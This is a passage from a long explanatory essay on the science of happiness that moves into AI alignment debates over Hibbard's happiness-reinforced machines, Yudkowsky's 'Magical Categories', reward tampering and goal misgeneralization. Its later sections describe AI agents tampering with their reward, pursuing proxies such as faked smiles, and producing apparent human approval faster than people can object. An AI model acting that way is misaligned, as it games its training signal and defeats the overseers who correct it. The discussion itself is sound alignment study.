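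In at least one case, stimulation seems to have produced happiness itself. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins (2012) describe a German man who had an electrode near his accumbens for severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. As his doctors raised the voltage he became happier, until he felt so good that it worried him. They settled on a moderate setting, which controlled his symptoms. He later asked them to turn it up a little to make him happier still, and they refused because his illness no longer called for it. If his account is right, electricity can raise a person's mood beyond what relieving an illness does, at least for a while. But he was one man, he knew when the voltage was changing, and nobody followed him for months at the higher setting.

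### How to tell whether someone has found it

Anyone who claims to have found happiness in the brain, or to have a device that increases it, should be able to pass four tests:

- It predicts what people report. The researcher should be able to scan somebody new and say how good that person feels before asking. She should also be able to tell pleasure from excitement, since a man who has just won a bet and a man who has just lost one may both be highly aroused.
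- It generalises across pleasures. A pattern that she found with chocolate should also appear when people listen to music or hear good news about a friend. If it doesn't, she has found something about food.
- Changing it changes how people feel. Raising the activity should make them feel better and lowering it should make them feel worse, and neither they nor the person questioning them should know which has happened.
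- It is more than motivation. People should enjoy what they already have more, and not only seek more of it. A simple way to check is to give them the reward without any effort, as Berridge does with his rats, and to ask separately how much they like it and how much more they want.

Dopamine fails the third and fourth tests. The hotspots do well on the fourth in rats, but nobody has run the first two on them in people. Early results for Kragel's pattern on the second test are promising, and the drug that weakened the pattern suggests how to attempt the third. Researchers could give volunteers naloxone or a placebo, let them taste, listen and laugh in the scanner, and see whether the people whose pattern weakened most also enjoyed themselves least. Strengthening the pattern would be the harder half of the test. Opioid drugs might do it, but they can also make people want more of them, so the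 researchers would have to keep asking both questions.

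## Whether brains settle into happiness or work to increase it

If the brain settles back to its usual level of happiness, a drug or an electrode that makes someone happier today may not keep them happier next year. But if the brain is already working to become as happy as it can, making someone happier may only require removing obstacles. The evidence on the first possibility comes mostly from surveys of people whose lives changed suddenly, and the evidence on the second comes mostly from experiments on reward and learning.

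### Set points

Psychologists use the term "set point" for the level of happiness to which a person supposedly returns. In the simplest version of the idea, the gap between present happiness and the set point shrinks by the same proportion in every period. Suppose a woman's set point is 7 out of 10, she drops to 3 when she loses her job, and half the gap closes every three months. She will be at 5 after three months, 6 after six months and 6.5 after nine months. If a promotion had instead lifted her to 9, she would have come down to 8, then 7.5, then 7.25 over the same nine months.

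The most famous evidence for this is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a small 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people from the same areas as the winners. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

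The accident victims in this study averaged 2.96, well below the comparison group, yet people often cite it as proof that anyone can get used to anything. The victims expected to be about as happy as everyone else in a couple of years, but the researchers interviewed them only once, within a year of the accident. The result for the winners is also weak, because nobody had measured their happiness before they won and because a study with 22 people in each group will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

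Panel studies, which question the same people every year, avoid both problems. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2003) used a panel of more than 24,000 Germans and found that people were slightly more satisfied with their lives around the time they married, but soon returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years on average to recover. This looks like settling, but disability is different. In 2007 Lucas reported on 679 people in the German panel who had become disabled, using about seven years of answers from before the disability and seven from after. Their satisfaction fell and then hardly recovered.

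Later lottery studies also found lasting changes. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald (2007) found that medium-sized wins in Britain improved mental well-being two years later. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, with no sign of the effect fading, but the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Money may improve how people judge their lives more than how they feel, so there could be a set point for mood even if there isn't one for satisfaction.

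Set points, if they exist, can also move. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005) compared the first and last five years of seventeen years of German survey answers. About a quarter of the people changed significantly, and nearly one in ten moved by three points or more on a ten-point scale. Heritable traits can change too. Height is more heritable than happiness, yet better food made whole populations taller. So some psychologists were wrong to infer that trying to become happier is futile from twin studies, which suggest that almost half of the variation in well-being between people is genetic.

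Even a complete recovery would not show that the brain had settled by itself. A widow whose satisfaction returns after eight years may have spent those years making friends and learning to cook for one. She may also have lowered her standard for a 7. A yearly questionnaire can't distinguish these explanations, so it helps to look at experiments in which researchers disturbed a brain state directly and watched what happened.

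### Line attractors in mice

A set point is like the bottom of the marble's bowl. If the marble were in a level gutter instead, it would still roll back down when pushed up the side, but it would stay at its new position when rolled along the gutter. Mathematicians call the bottom of the gutter a line attractor. A brain circuit that behaved like this could store how intense a state was as a position along the line, with more intense states further along.

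In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) found signs of such a circuit in male mice. They used tiny microscopes mounted on the animals' heads to record the activity of individual cells in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus is a small structure deep in the brain that helps to control eating, mating and fighting. Stimulating VMHvl cells can make a mouse attack, but few of them are active only during attacks, so it was unclear how they controlled the behaviour.

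The researchers fitted a mathematical model that reduced the activity of all the recorded cells to seven or eight numbers changing over time. The model also estimated how quickly each number would fade if nothing further happened. One would take over 100 seconds to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value (its time constant), far longer than the others. This number averaged 0.30 when the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 when it attacked. It stayed high in the pauses between attacks, and faded more slowly in mice that spent more of their time attacking.

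In some sessions the researchers took the intruder away and put in another male 30 to 60 seconds later. The newcomer's arrival pushed the activity off the line, but the activity soon returned to nearly the same place, as it would with a line attractor. But the model described only what the cells did, so another part of the brain might have been feeding them a slowly changing signal.

To rule this out, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, changed the activity themselves. The mice couldn't fight because the equipment required their heads to be held still. But many of the same cells become active when a mouse watches other mice fight, so the researchers let each mouse watch a fight and picked the five cells that contributed most to the slow signal. They then removed the fighting mice and switched on those five cells with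 pulses of light, 20 seconds apart.

Each of the first few pulses moved the activity further along the line. It slipped back a little between pulses, but not to where it had started, and it stopped advancing after the third pulse. When the researchers stimulated five cells that contributed to a faster signal, the activity briefly left the line and then came back. When they first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position, not the original one. This is strong evidence that the circuit can hold a state at different levels, at least for a short time.

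Both research groups describe this as an internal state of aggressiveness, and the 2024 title includes the word "affective". But stimulating the cells produced no obvious change in the behaviour of the mice, whose heads were fixed, and mice can't report what they feel. Nair and colleagues also found a line attractor in the VMHvl during mating, built mostly from different cells. The position along that line followed the male's progress from sniffing to mounting to intercourse, and they suggest that it reflects the intensity of a motive. In Berridge's terms, that sounds more like wanting than liking, although a mating state might seem closer to happiness than an aggressive one.

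These experiments show that a mammal's brain can hold an emotional state in place, but neither tested for happiness, which may work differently. The researchers found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus that controls mating. Activity there moved in loops, so brain circuits for closely related behaviour can have quite different dynamics.

The timescales are also very different. Even with a time constant of 200 seconds, less than a thousandth of the activity would be left after half an hour, while people take months or years to recover from a bereavement. A line attractor for mood would also hold people wherever recent events had left them, which is nearly the opposite of returning them to a fixed level.

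### An equation for momentary happiness

If the brain worked to increase its own happiness, we might expect people to become happier as they got more of what they were trying to get. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The participants usually made money, but on average they were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

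Their happiness went up and down a great deal in between, and the researchers found an equation that followed it fairly well:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here *t* is the number of the latest choice, and each sum runs over all the choices *j* from the first to the latest. CR is the certain (guaranteed) reward, if the player took one. EV is the expected value of a gamble, the average of its two outcomes. RPE is the reward prediction error, the amount the player received minus the expected value. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ give the importance of CR, EV and RPE, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats this baseline as a happiness set point.

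The forgetting factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had about 8 per cent (0.61⁵) of the effect of a pound just won.

All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expectations. To see what this implies, suppose that *w*₀ = 50, *w*₂ = 4 and *w*₃ = 8 points per pound, and γ = 0.6. (These weights are invented, but they are in the right order.) A player takes three gambles:

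| Gamble | Result | EV | RPE | Effect of this gamble | Happiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 or £0 | £2 | 1 | +1 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 50 + 12 = 62 |
| £2 or £0 | £0 | 1 | −1 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 50 + 7.2 − 4 = 53.2 |
| £2 or −£2 | £2 | 0 | +2 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 50 + 4.3 − 2.4 + 16 = 67.9 |

The player wins £2 in both the first and third gambles, but the third win has a larger effect because she expected less. If the third gamble had offered £2 or £0, the same win would have left her at 63.9 instead of 67.9.

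In general, the prediction error is the reward *R* minus EV, so the effect of a gamble is *w*₂EV + *w*₃(*R* − EV), which equals *w*₃*R* − (*w*₃ − *w*₂)EV. With these weights, each extra pound the player expected lowers her happiness by 4 points once she knows the result. Even winning nothing can make her happier. If she had an equal chance of getting £0 or losing £2, EV is −1, and a result of £0 adds 4 points.

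Low expectations are not always best, because they take away some pleasure before the result arrives. In another version of the experiment, the researchers hid half of the results, and people were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could exploit the equation by announcing a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then a delay of only one hour, though they add that this might have other bad consequences for the airline.

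The equation also implies a weaker treadmill than people usually imagine. Suppose the player's gambles permanently improve by £1 on average. While the extra pound still surprises her, it adds 8 points each time, and because the effect of earlier pounds fades by the factor γ = 0.6, the total approaches 8/(1 − 0.6) = 20 points. Once she expects the pound, it no longer surprises her, but the expectation still adds 4 points each time, for a total of 10. With these invented weights, half of the gain would last, and some of it would last whenever the weight on expectations is positive. A real player might also get used to good gambles, and the equation has no term for that.

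The result has held up well. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones for points. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed it in a preregistered 2021 study, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* also reports positive weights in two studies of social decisions.

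But the original equation explained slightly less than half of the variation in people's ratings, and people who rate their happiness every few gambles may mostly be describing how the game is going. The researchers partly addressed the second problem in one experiment by keeping players' total earnings on the screen, and the pattern didn't change. In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose with the same quantities as happiness did, but the researchers could not show that the gambles affected people's feelings through this activity.

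### Why a brain might need such a signal

A learner needs prediction errors to improve. If a man expects the bus at eight and it comes at ten past, he can use the ten-minute difference to correct his expectation. Happiness might therefore be part of the way people learn. Eran Eldar and colleagues (2016) proposed that mood reflects whether things in general are getting better or worse. An animal that finds more fruit than it expected on several trees in spring can save time by expecting more from all the other trees too, and a good mood might raise its expectations in this way.

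Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tried to separate learning from reward. They had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, which changed at random, so players had nothing to learn about it, but they had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Someone who gives her car a 30 per cent chance and sees it win has a probability prediction error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whether the prize is large or small. If she had given it an 80 per cent chance, the error would be 0.2.

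The players considered the size of the prize when they chose a car, but it did little to explain their happiness. When the better car stayed the same, an equation based on errors about probability explained 50 per cent of the variation in happiness, and one based on errors about reward explained 38 per cent. When the better car kept changing, the figures were 44 and 39 per cent. This suggests that people can want a big prize, and choose accordingly, without being much happier to win it than to win a small one.

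The paper's title overstates the results. An equation based only on recent wins and losses, with no estimate of probability, fitted about as well as the researchers' best one, so many players may simply have enjoyed winning. The players also learned about three times faster when the better car kept changing, but the number of past races that affected their happiness stayed much the same. If happiness directly reflected the learning process, the two should probably have changed together.

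Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution would have produced creatures that get used to good things and compare themselves with others. They simulated simple agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and corrects it a little after every attempt. The researchers judged the agents by the reward *r* that they collected from their environment, but let them learn from a different quantity:

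f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The second term lowers the reward when the agent already expected it, which resembles getting used to something. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level ρ. The researchers then searched for the weights that made the agents collect the most actual reward over their lifetimes, much as evolution might select for whatever helps an animal reproduce.

Agents that learned from all three terms did much better in many environments than agents that learned only from *r*, especially when rewards were rare or the environment changed. Comparison helped by making the agents explore. Suppose an agent first assumes that every action is worth 0, and its first action brings a reward of 0.2. An ordinary agent may repeat that action for a long time because it looks better than the others. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.5 registers 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the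 untried actions look better and it tries one of them.

When Dubey and colleagues treated *f* as the agent's happiness at each moment, the successful agents were less happy than the ordinary ones. Agents did badly when their aspiration level was too high, or when many options were almost equally good and they kept switching between them, permanently dissatisfied. The simulation shows that dissatisfaction can be useful to a learner, but the researchers assumed that *f* was happiness, and there is no reason to think that the agents felt anything. It offers a possible reason for the treadmill, but it isn't evidence that evolution produced it that way.

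*An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing* reaches a similar view in a different way. In its model, people's experience of well-being results from processes that detect errors in their predictions and adjust their behaviour in response.

### Using happiness without aiming at it

The brain may use happiness as a guide rather than try to get as much of it as possible, much as a child looking for a hidden thimble uses another child's calls of "warmer" and "colder". If a recording repeated "warmer" wherever she went, she would hear it more often than in a normal game, but the calls would no longer help her find the thimble. If happiness works this way, Qualia Computing was right to warn against constant maximum reward, because a person in that state might not notice that a friendship needed attention.

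This doesn't mean people must stay as unhappy as they are now. In the equation for momentary happiness, raising the baseline *w*₀ by 20 points makes the player happier after every gamble without changing the differences between gambles. Pearce's plan to reprogramme the treadmill would have to do something like this. But mood may have a ceiling. If a player's baseline were 95 on a scale that ended at 100, a win worth 12 points would feel the same as one worth 16. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a limit, or whether anything in it corresponds to *w*₀ and can be changed separately.

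The distinction between using a signal and aiming at it applies to any system that learns from reward. A simple agent might learn to find cheese at one end of a maze. Whenever it reaches the cheese, its program raises the estimated values of the turns that led there, and it comes to choose those turns. The reward has shaped the agent's behavior, but the agent does not represent reward as a goal. If it could also get reward by tampering with the computer's memory, it would not try to, because it has never done so and nothing has raised the estimated value of that action.

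Alex Turner made this argument about artificial agents in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He sees reward primarily as something that changes how an agent thinks, and thinks we shouldn't assume the agent will want it. But the agent's estimates are predictions of reward, so within the maze it behaves as if it were pursuing reward. If it tampered with the memory by accident, the enormous reward would make it do so again, much as Olds's rats kept pressing the lever once they had discovered what it did. An agent that understood how its rewards were produced might also work out how to tamper without first doing so by accident, and whether it would then want to depends on what its training had made it care about.

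People understand their rewards fairly well. A woman who visits a friend probably does so partly because earlier visits were pleasant, but she may now care about the friend and think little about the pleasure. Most people have heard that heroin feels wonderful and still don't want to try it, which would be odd if their brains simply pursued whatever was most likely to make them happy.

Feelings seem to affect what people choose. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), participants repeatedly chose one of two pictures, winning or losing money, and periodically reported how pleasant they felt. In the first study, with 101 people, their feelings depended on the reward they got, whether it was better than expected, and what the other picture would have paid. Across three tasks, people preferred options that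 had made them feel better, even after the researchers accounted for the money.

This counts against the idea that happiness is only a by-product of learning. But the researchers measured people's feelings and didn't manipulate them, so something else attractive about an option could have caused both the feeling and the choice. Even if the feelings did influence the choices, they could have done so by strengthening whatever the person had just done, as the cheese does in the maze. To show that people aim at happiness, we would want to see them find a new way to reach it when the usual way was blocked.

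Maxime Taquet and colleagues (2016) used a phone app to follow the moods and activities of over 28,000 people for an average of 27 days. When people felt bad, they were more likely to turn next to something that usually lifts the mood, such as sport, and when they felt good, they were more likely to do something useful but unpleasant, such as housework. Someone who wanted only to be as happy as possible would not choose to do housework when in a good mood. The study therefore offers some evidence that people act to lift a low mood and otherwise get on with other things.

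Someone who wants to increase her happiness therefore can't assume that her brain will help. Her happiness may return to a lower level than she would like, and she may use a good mood to get through a dull chore, such as doing the accounts, rather than to prolong the mood.

### Whether other minds would end up with happiness

If a progress signal is so useful to a learner, other minds might develop one too, which would make happiness an attractor in the evolutionary sense. Jessica Taylor, who reviewed Johnson's *Principia Qualia*, suggested this in an online discussion with Yudkowsky in 2022. They were discussing whether a future controlled by a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, would contain anything of value.

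Taylor thought it might. Such a machine would still have to solve mathematical problems, explore and build an accurate picture of the world, because these things help with almost any goal. It would also need a signal to track its progress, which it would combine with other information. She wasn't sure how to define happiness, but one way is by its role in a mind, and a progress signal that guides learning has roughly that role. She argued that the existence of such a system in humans is some evidence that evolution tends to produce it, though a mind with a different design might do the same job with other parts.

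Yudkowsky replied that people who imagine such a signal feels anything like happiness from the inside are making a mistake of fact. He thought they disagreed with him about facts rather than values, and expected them to agree if they knew what he knew about minds. He attributed the mistake to people not understanding what conscious experience is and trying to define it with the first simple description that occurs to them, such as compressing information or tracking progress. Simple abilities like these are useful to nearly every mind, so nearly every mind will seem to be conscious.

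Others in the discussion objected that he was relying on a theory of consciousness he had never published. One pointed out that pleasure and pain certainly seem central to how humans seek some things and avoid others. This person thought it was reasonable, without a convincing theory to the contrary, to consider it fairly likely that other minds would have such feelings too.

Yudkowsky's point about the signal is hard to deny. Dubey and colleagues simulated agents with a signal that rose when things went better than expected, and a few lines of code were enough to produce it. Hardly anyone would call those agents happy. If Taylor's definition included them, "happiness" would no longer mean what Johannes or Pearce wants to increase. Taylor could add conditions, such as requiring the signal to affect attention, memory and plans all at once, as mood does in humans, but somebody would then have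 to show that these conditions are enough for feeling.

His stronger claim, that these minds would have nothing like happiness, needs more support than he gave. In humans, at least, a signal of this sort comes with a feeling, and we don't know why. We also can't infer much from humans about how often evolution would produce the same result. Humans, dogs and rats may all have inherited their feelings from one ancestor, in which case they count as a single example. The octopus would be a better test because it is a far more distant relative. Researchers could find out whether an octopus has a signal that rises when a crab is larger than it expected, but they would still have to determine whether the octopus felt pleased.

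## Teaching the concept from examples and from text

A machine could learn to recognise happiness in people even if it could never be happy itself. Parents teach a child the word "happy" by pointing out examples, and programmers can teach a machine in a similar way. They label photographs "happy" or "unhappy", and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. This method, called supervised learning, seems to avoid the need to define happiness or to find a state in the brain that corresponds to it.

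### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made the best-known proposal of this kind. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how people could live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He didn't trust fixed rules, such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a clever enough machine might look for loopholes. He preferred to give machines emotions that would guide what they learned, above all an unconditional love of all humans.

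Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability permanently into more capable machines. Human happiness would reinforce whatever such a machine had just done, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, so it could consider effects years away.

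Hibbard saw that a machine told to maximise average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people score 5, 5 and −4, the average is 2, and the death of the third person raises it to 5. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard suggested continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible score. If that score is −10, the same death lowers the average from 2 to 0.

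Yudkowsky raised a different problem on a mailing list in May 2003. He thought Hibbard's machine could meet its goal by giving everyone a drug that made them look ecstatic, or by replacing them with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. It would seem to work well while it was too weak to do either.

Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that Yudkowsky had described a simple reflex, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent machine, he argued, would have a model of the world and would learn from it that happiness goes with friends, freedom and a worthwhile job, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that babies first value warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values grow into love for their mothers. He himself loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

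The example of babies shows that simple rewards can produce much richer values in at least one kind of learner, which fits Turner's view that reward shapes what an agent cares about without necessarily becoming its goal. But babies have human brains, which evolution has prepared for attachment. Hibbard also cared about his wife and not only her voice, so a tape recording would not have satisfied him. A model of the world can help a machine get what it values, but a machine that valued only the sound could use an excellent model to find the easiest way of producing it.

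Hibbard's 2004 paper dropped the machine's fixed concept of happiness. Instead, one part of the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would treat agreement from the people it currently recognised as a sign that it was right. Another part would learn how to act, with happiness as its reward. Hibbard also wanted long-term happiness to count heavily, so that the machine would not sacrifice people's futures to immediate pleasure, and a political process to settle the details.

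In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted only the 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had ignored the newer version, confused the proposal with a crude neural network, and assumed a machine unable to make distinctions that any human finds trivial. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, since a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

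On 12 June 2006 Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell them apart and still put them in the same category. A new assistant in a greengrocer's can tell a tomato from an apple by looking, but he may still put the tomatoes with the fruit if he doesn't know how the shop sorts its stock. This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to imagine a machine that recognised emotions as accurately as any human, and Yudkowsky said it would be better to speak of a machine that classified them in the same way as humans.

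Yudkowsky was less fair to the 2004 revision and saw no relevant difference between it and the original. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he wrote that the revision would lead the machine to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. But this assumes that the machine already misjudges what counts as a programmer. Until then, people could tell it that mannequins don't count, and it would learn from that. The revision is a real improvement as long as people can notice mistakes and the machine recognises their objections. It offers much less protection against a machine that can produce the appearance of agreement faster than people can object.

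### The number of categories that fit the examples

*Magical Categories* also makes a more general argument against learning from examples, which it introduces with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true, but the story shows why testing a program on more examples of the same kind may not reveal what it has learned.

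He then counts the categories that a program could learn. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. If each is black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A category includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories.

For example, an image of 2 by 2 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort these into "happy" and "unhappy", and each defines a different category of happy images. Suppose a teacher labels ten of the images. Any way of sorting the other six fits her labels, so 2⁶ = 64 categories remain. For each unlabelled image, 32 of these categories include it and 32 don't. In general, if there are *N* images and the teacher has labelled *k* of them, 2^(*N* − *k*) categories remain. Examples alone can't settle the category until she has labelled every image.

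A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some categories over others before it sees any examples. The counting argument proves this, but it doesn't show that the bias will be bad. A child who learns the word "dog" from twenty dogs faces an equally vast number of possible categories. Nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of pictures that no child or practical learning program would consider.

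The more serious difficulty is that even two sensible categories can fit the same examples. If the happy examples are photographs of smiling people and the others show frowns, cats, boats and a car, the learner could form the category "smiling human" or the category "anything with a smiling face". The two categories give different answers only for a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky thinks the right answer is obvious to humans because we know what we want the category for. For a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, we would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

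He adds that people sometimes have to extend a concept by moral argument. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do in her case, because medical technology had created a question that nobody faced then.

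How far this applies to happiness depends on whether happiness is a single state. If "happiness" means well-being, new cases probably require new value judgements. But if hedonic tone is a natural kind, a learner could draw the concept's boundary correctly by finding the state itself. It would still have to identify the concept with that state rather than with any of the outward signs that accompany it in the examples.

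### Three ways the lesson can fail

Arguments about Hibbard's plan often run together three failures:

- The machine learns the wrong category. A program trained on portraits might respond to upturned mouths or good lighting.
- The machine learns what looks happy to an observer. It might then count a woman who smiles politely at her husband's funeral.
- The machine learns the right category but pursues something else. A confidence trickster may understand better than most people what would make his victim happy.

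More varied photographs would help with upturned mouths and good lighting, but they may not help with the woman at the funeral, because the labels are wrong. Suppose that observers label 1,000 photographs and mistake hidden grief for happiness in 50 of them. A program that recognised happiness perfectly would match only 950 labels, while one that predicted what observers would say would match all 1,000. Training would therefore favour the second program, even with another million photographs labelled in the same way. Asking the people in the photographs how they felt would be better, although they can also be wrong or dishonest.

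The trickster's failure doesn't come from a mistake about happiness, so better teaching wouldn't fix it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can pursue an undesired goal even when its designers have specified the right one. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points. The scoring was correct and the agent was good at moving around and following, but it had learned to pursue following its partner, which had only coincided with earning points during training.

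### Whether learners converge

The counting argument is much less worrying if different learners tend to find the same categories. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. One of his standard examples is a gas. Its molecules move in very complicated ways, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. Any learner with limited memory has good reason to keep these summaries and ignore the individual molecules, so humans and machines might both form the concept of temperature.

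Happiness is a fairly good candidate for such a summary. A person who knows that her brother is happy can predict how he will sound on the phone, whether he will come to dinner and how he will take a joke. A learner that had to predict all these things might do so more efficiently by representing his mood as well as his smile.

Some evidence suggests that learners converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) compared programs trained on pictures with programs trained on text. Text programs that were better at their task more closely matched the picture programs in which things they treated as similar. But the match reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether this was a lot or a little. Both kinds of program also learn from human-made material, so they aren't independent of us in the way an alien would be.

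Convergence could narrow a huge number of possible categories to a short list, but several of those left might still be wrong. A learner trying to predict people's behaviour would have reason to form the categories "smiling", "says he is happy" and "seems happy to his friends". Its teacher would still need to show which category she meant, just as someone who points to water has to show that she doesn't mean liquids in general.

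### Faces with captions and videos with ratings

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong tried to make this choice explicit. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes a machine that gets rewards for images of smiling people. Those images all have the word "happy" written across them, and images of people who aren't smiling have "sad". Once the machine learns to change the writing, it can earn its reward without making anybody smile.

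*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turned this into a test called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, the word on each picture always matches the facial expression, so a program can succeed by reading the word or by looking at the face. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of word and expression, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The program is supposed to detect that two categories fit its training, produce both, and ask a human which to use.

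This is a sensible response to the counting argument, because a single question can decide between two categories. Armstrong's company also reported a method that could separate facial expressions from a coloured bar under the picture, although the colour is much easier to learn. But the approach works only if the right category is among the candidates and a picture can show the difference. Someone looking at a photograph of the polite widow can't tell the program whether it has learned happiness or the appearance of happiness.

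In *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues improved on Hibbard's source of labels by asking people about their own feelings. They collected 61,046 short videos, removed the sound, and had about thirteen people watch each one and choose from 27 emotions, such as joy, awkwardness and awe. A program had to learn the whole spread of answers for each video; for one, 79 per cent of viewers reported amusement and 14 per cent awkwardness. The program got a point if the emotion it rated highest was among the viewers' top three.

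Mazeika and colleagues also had people rank videos from a collection of 26,670 by how pleasant they were to watch. A program can learn from these comparisons to score every video, by adjusting its scores until the video people preferred usually has the higher one. It can then judge which of two frightening videos is worse to watch. The researchers were pleasantly surprised by how well the programs did, but they warned that their viewers did not represent the world's cultures and discouraged anyone from using the programs in practice.

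Other researchers trained a program to do the same for short written descriptions, and an online textbook on AI safety gives some of its scores. In one description, a train is heading towards three people and the narrator can pull a lever to divert it so that it hits only one. Pulling the lever scores −4.6 and doing nothing scores −7.9, which is the order most people would choose. Touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6, so the program rates an electric shock as worse than diverting the train and killing one person. It may be estimating how unpleasant the event is for the narrator, or it may be unreliable when it compares such different situations.

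The textbook suggests using scores like these as a filter, which would be less demanding than making them the goal. The agent would estimate an action's value, *Q*, and subtract a penalty γ if the action's wellbeing score fell below a threshold τ. Suppose τ is −5, γ is 10, and giving someone an electric shock has a wellbeing score of −6. If the shock was worth 4 points to the agent, the penalty would reduce its value to 4 − 10 = −6, and the agent would choose something else. A rough estimate of wellbeing is enough to rule out the shock, even if it couldn't identify the best life for anyone.

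### Pointing with a word

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have changed this dispute because they learn the concept of happiness before anyone tries to teach it to them. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes novels, letters and medical advice that use the word "happy", so the model also learns how people talk about fake smiles, drugs and disappointing success. Its developer can now specify the concept by writing "happy" instead of labelling photographs.

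Critics take this as a refutation of *Magical Categories*. The essay ridicules the hope that a simple word could carry everything a programmer wants, and compares it to training a neural network to play chess by showing it winning and losing moves. Strong chess programs now use neural networks, though usually together with a search through possible moves. A modern language model asked whether a galaxy full of molecular smileys would contain happy people will say that it wouldn't. The learners people have built seem to have much better biases than the essay led readers to expect.

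Defenders reply that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant by happiness but wouldn't care, and that the essay was never about whether a machine could understand it. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and they are right that a system's correct answer about smileys is little evidence of what it would do with the power to make them. Similarly, people know that sex evolved because it led to children, and they still use contraception.

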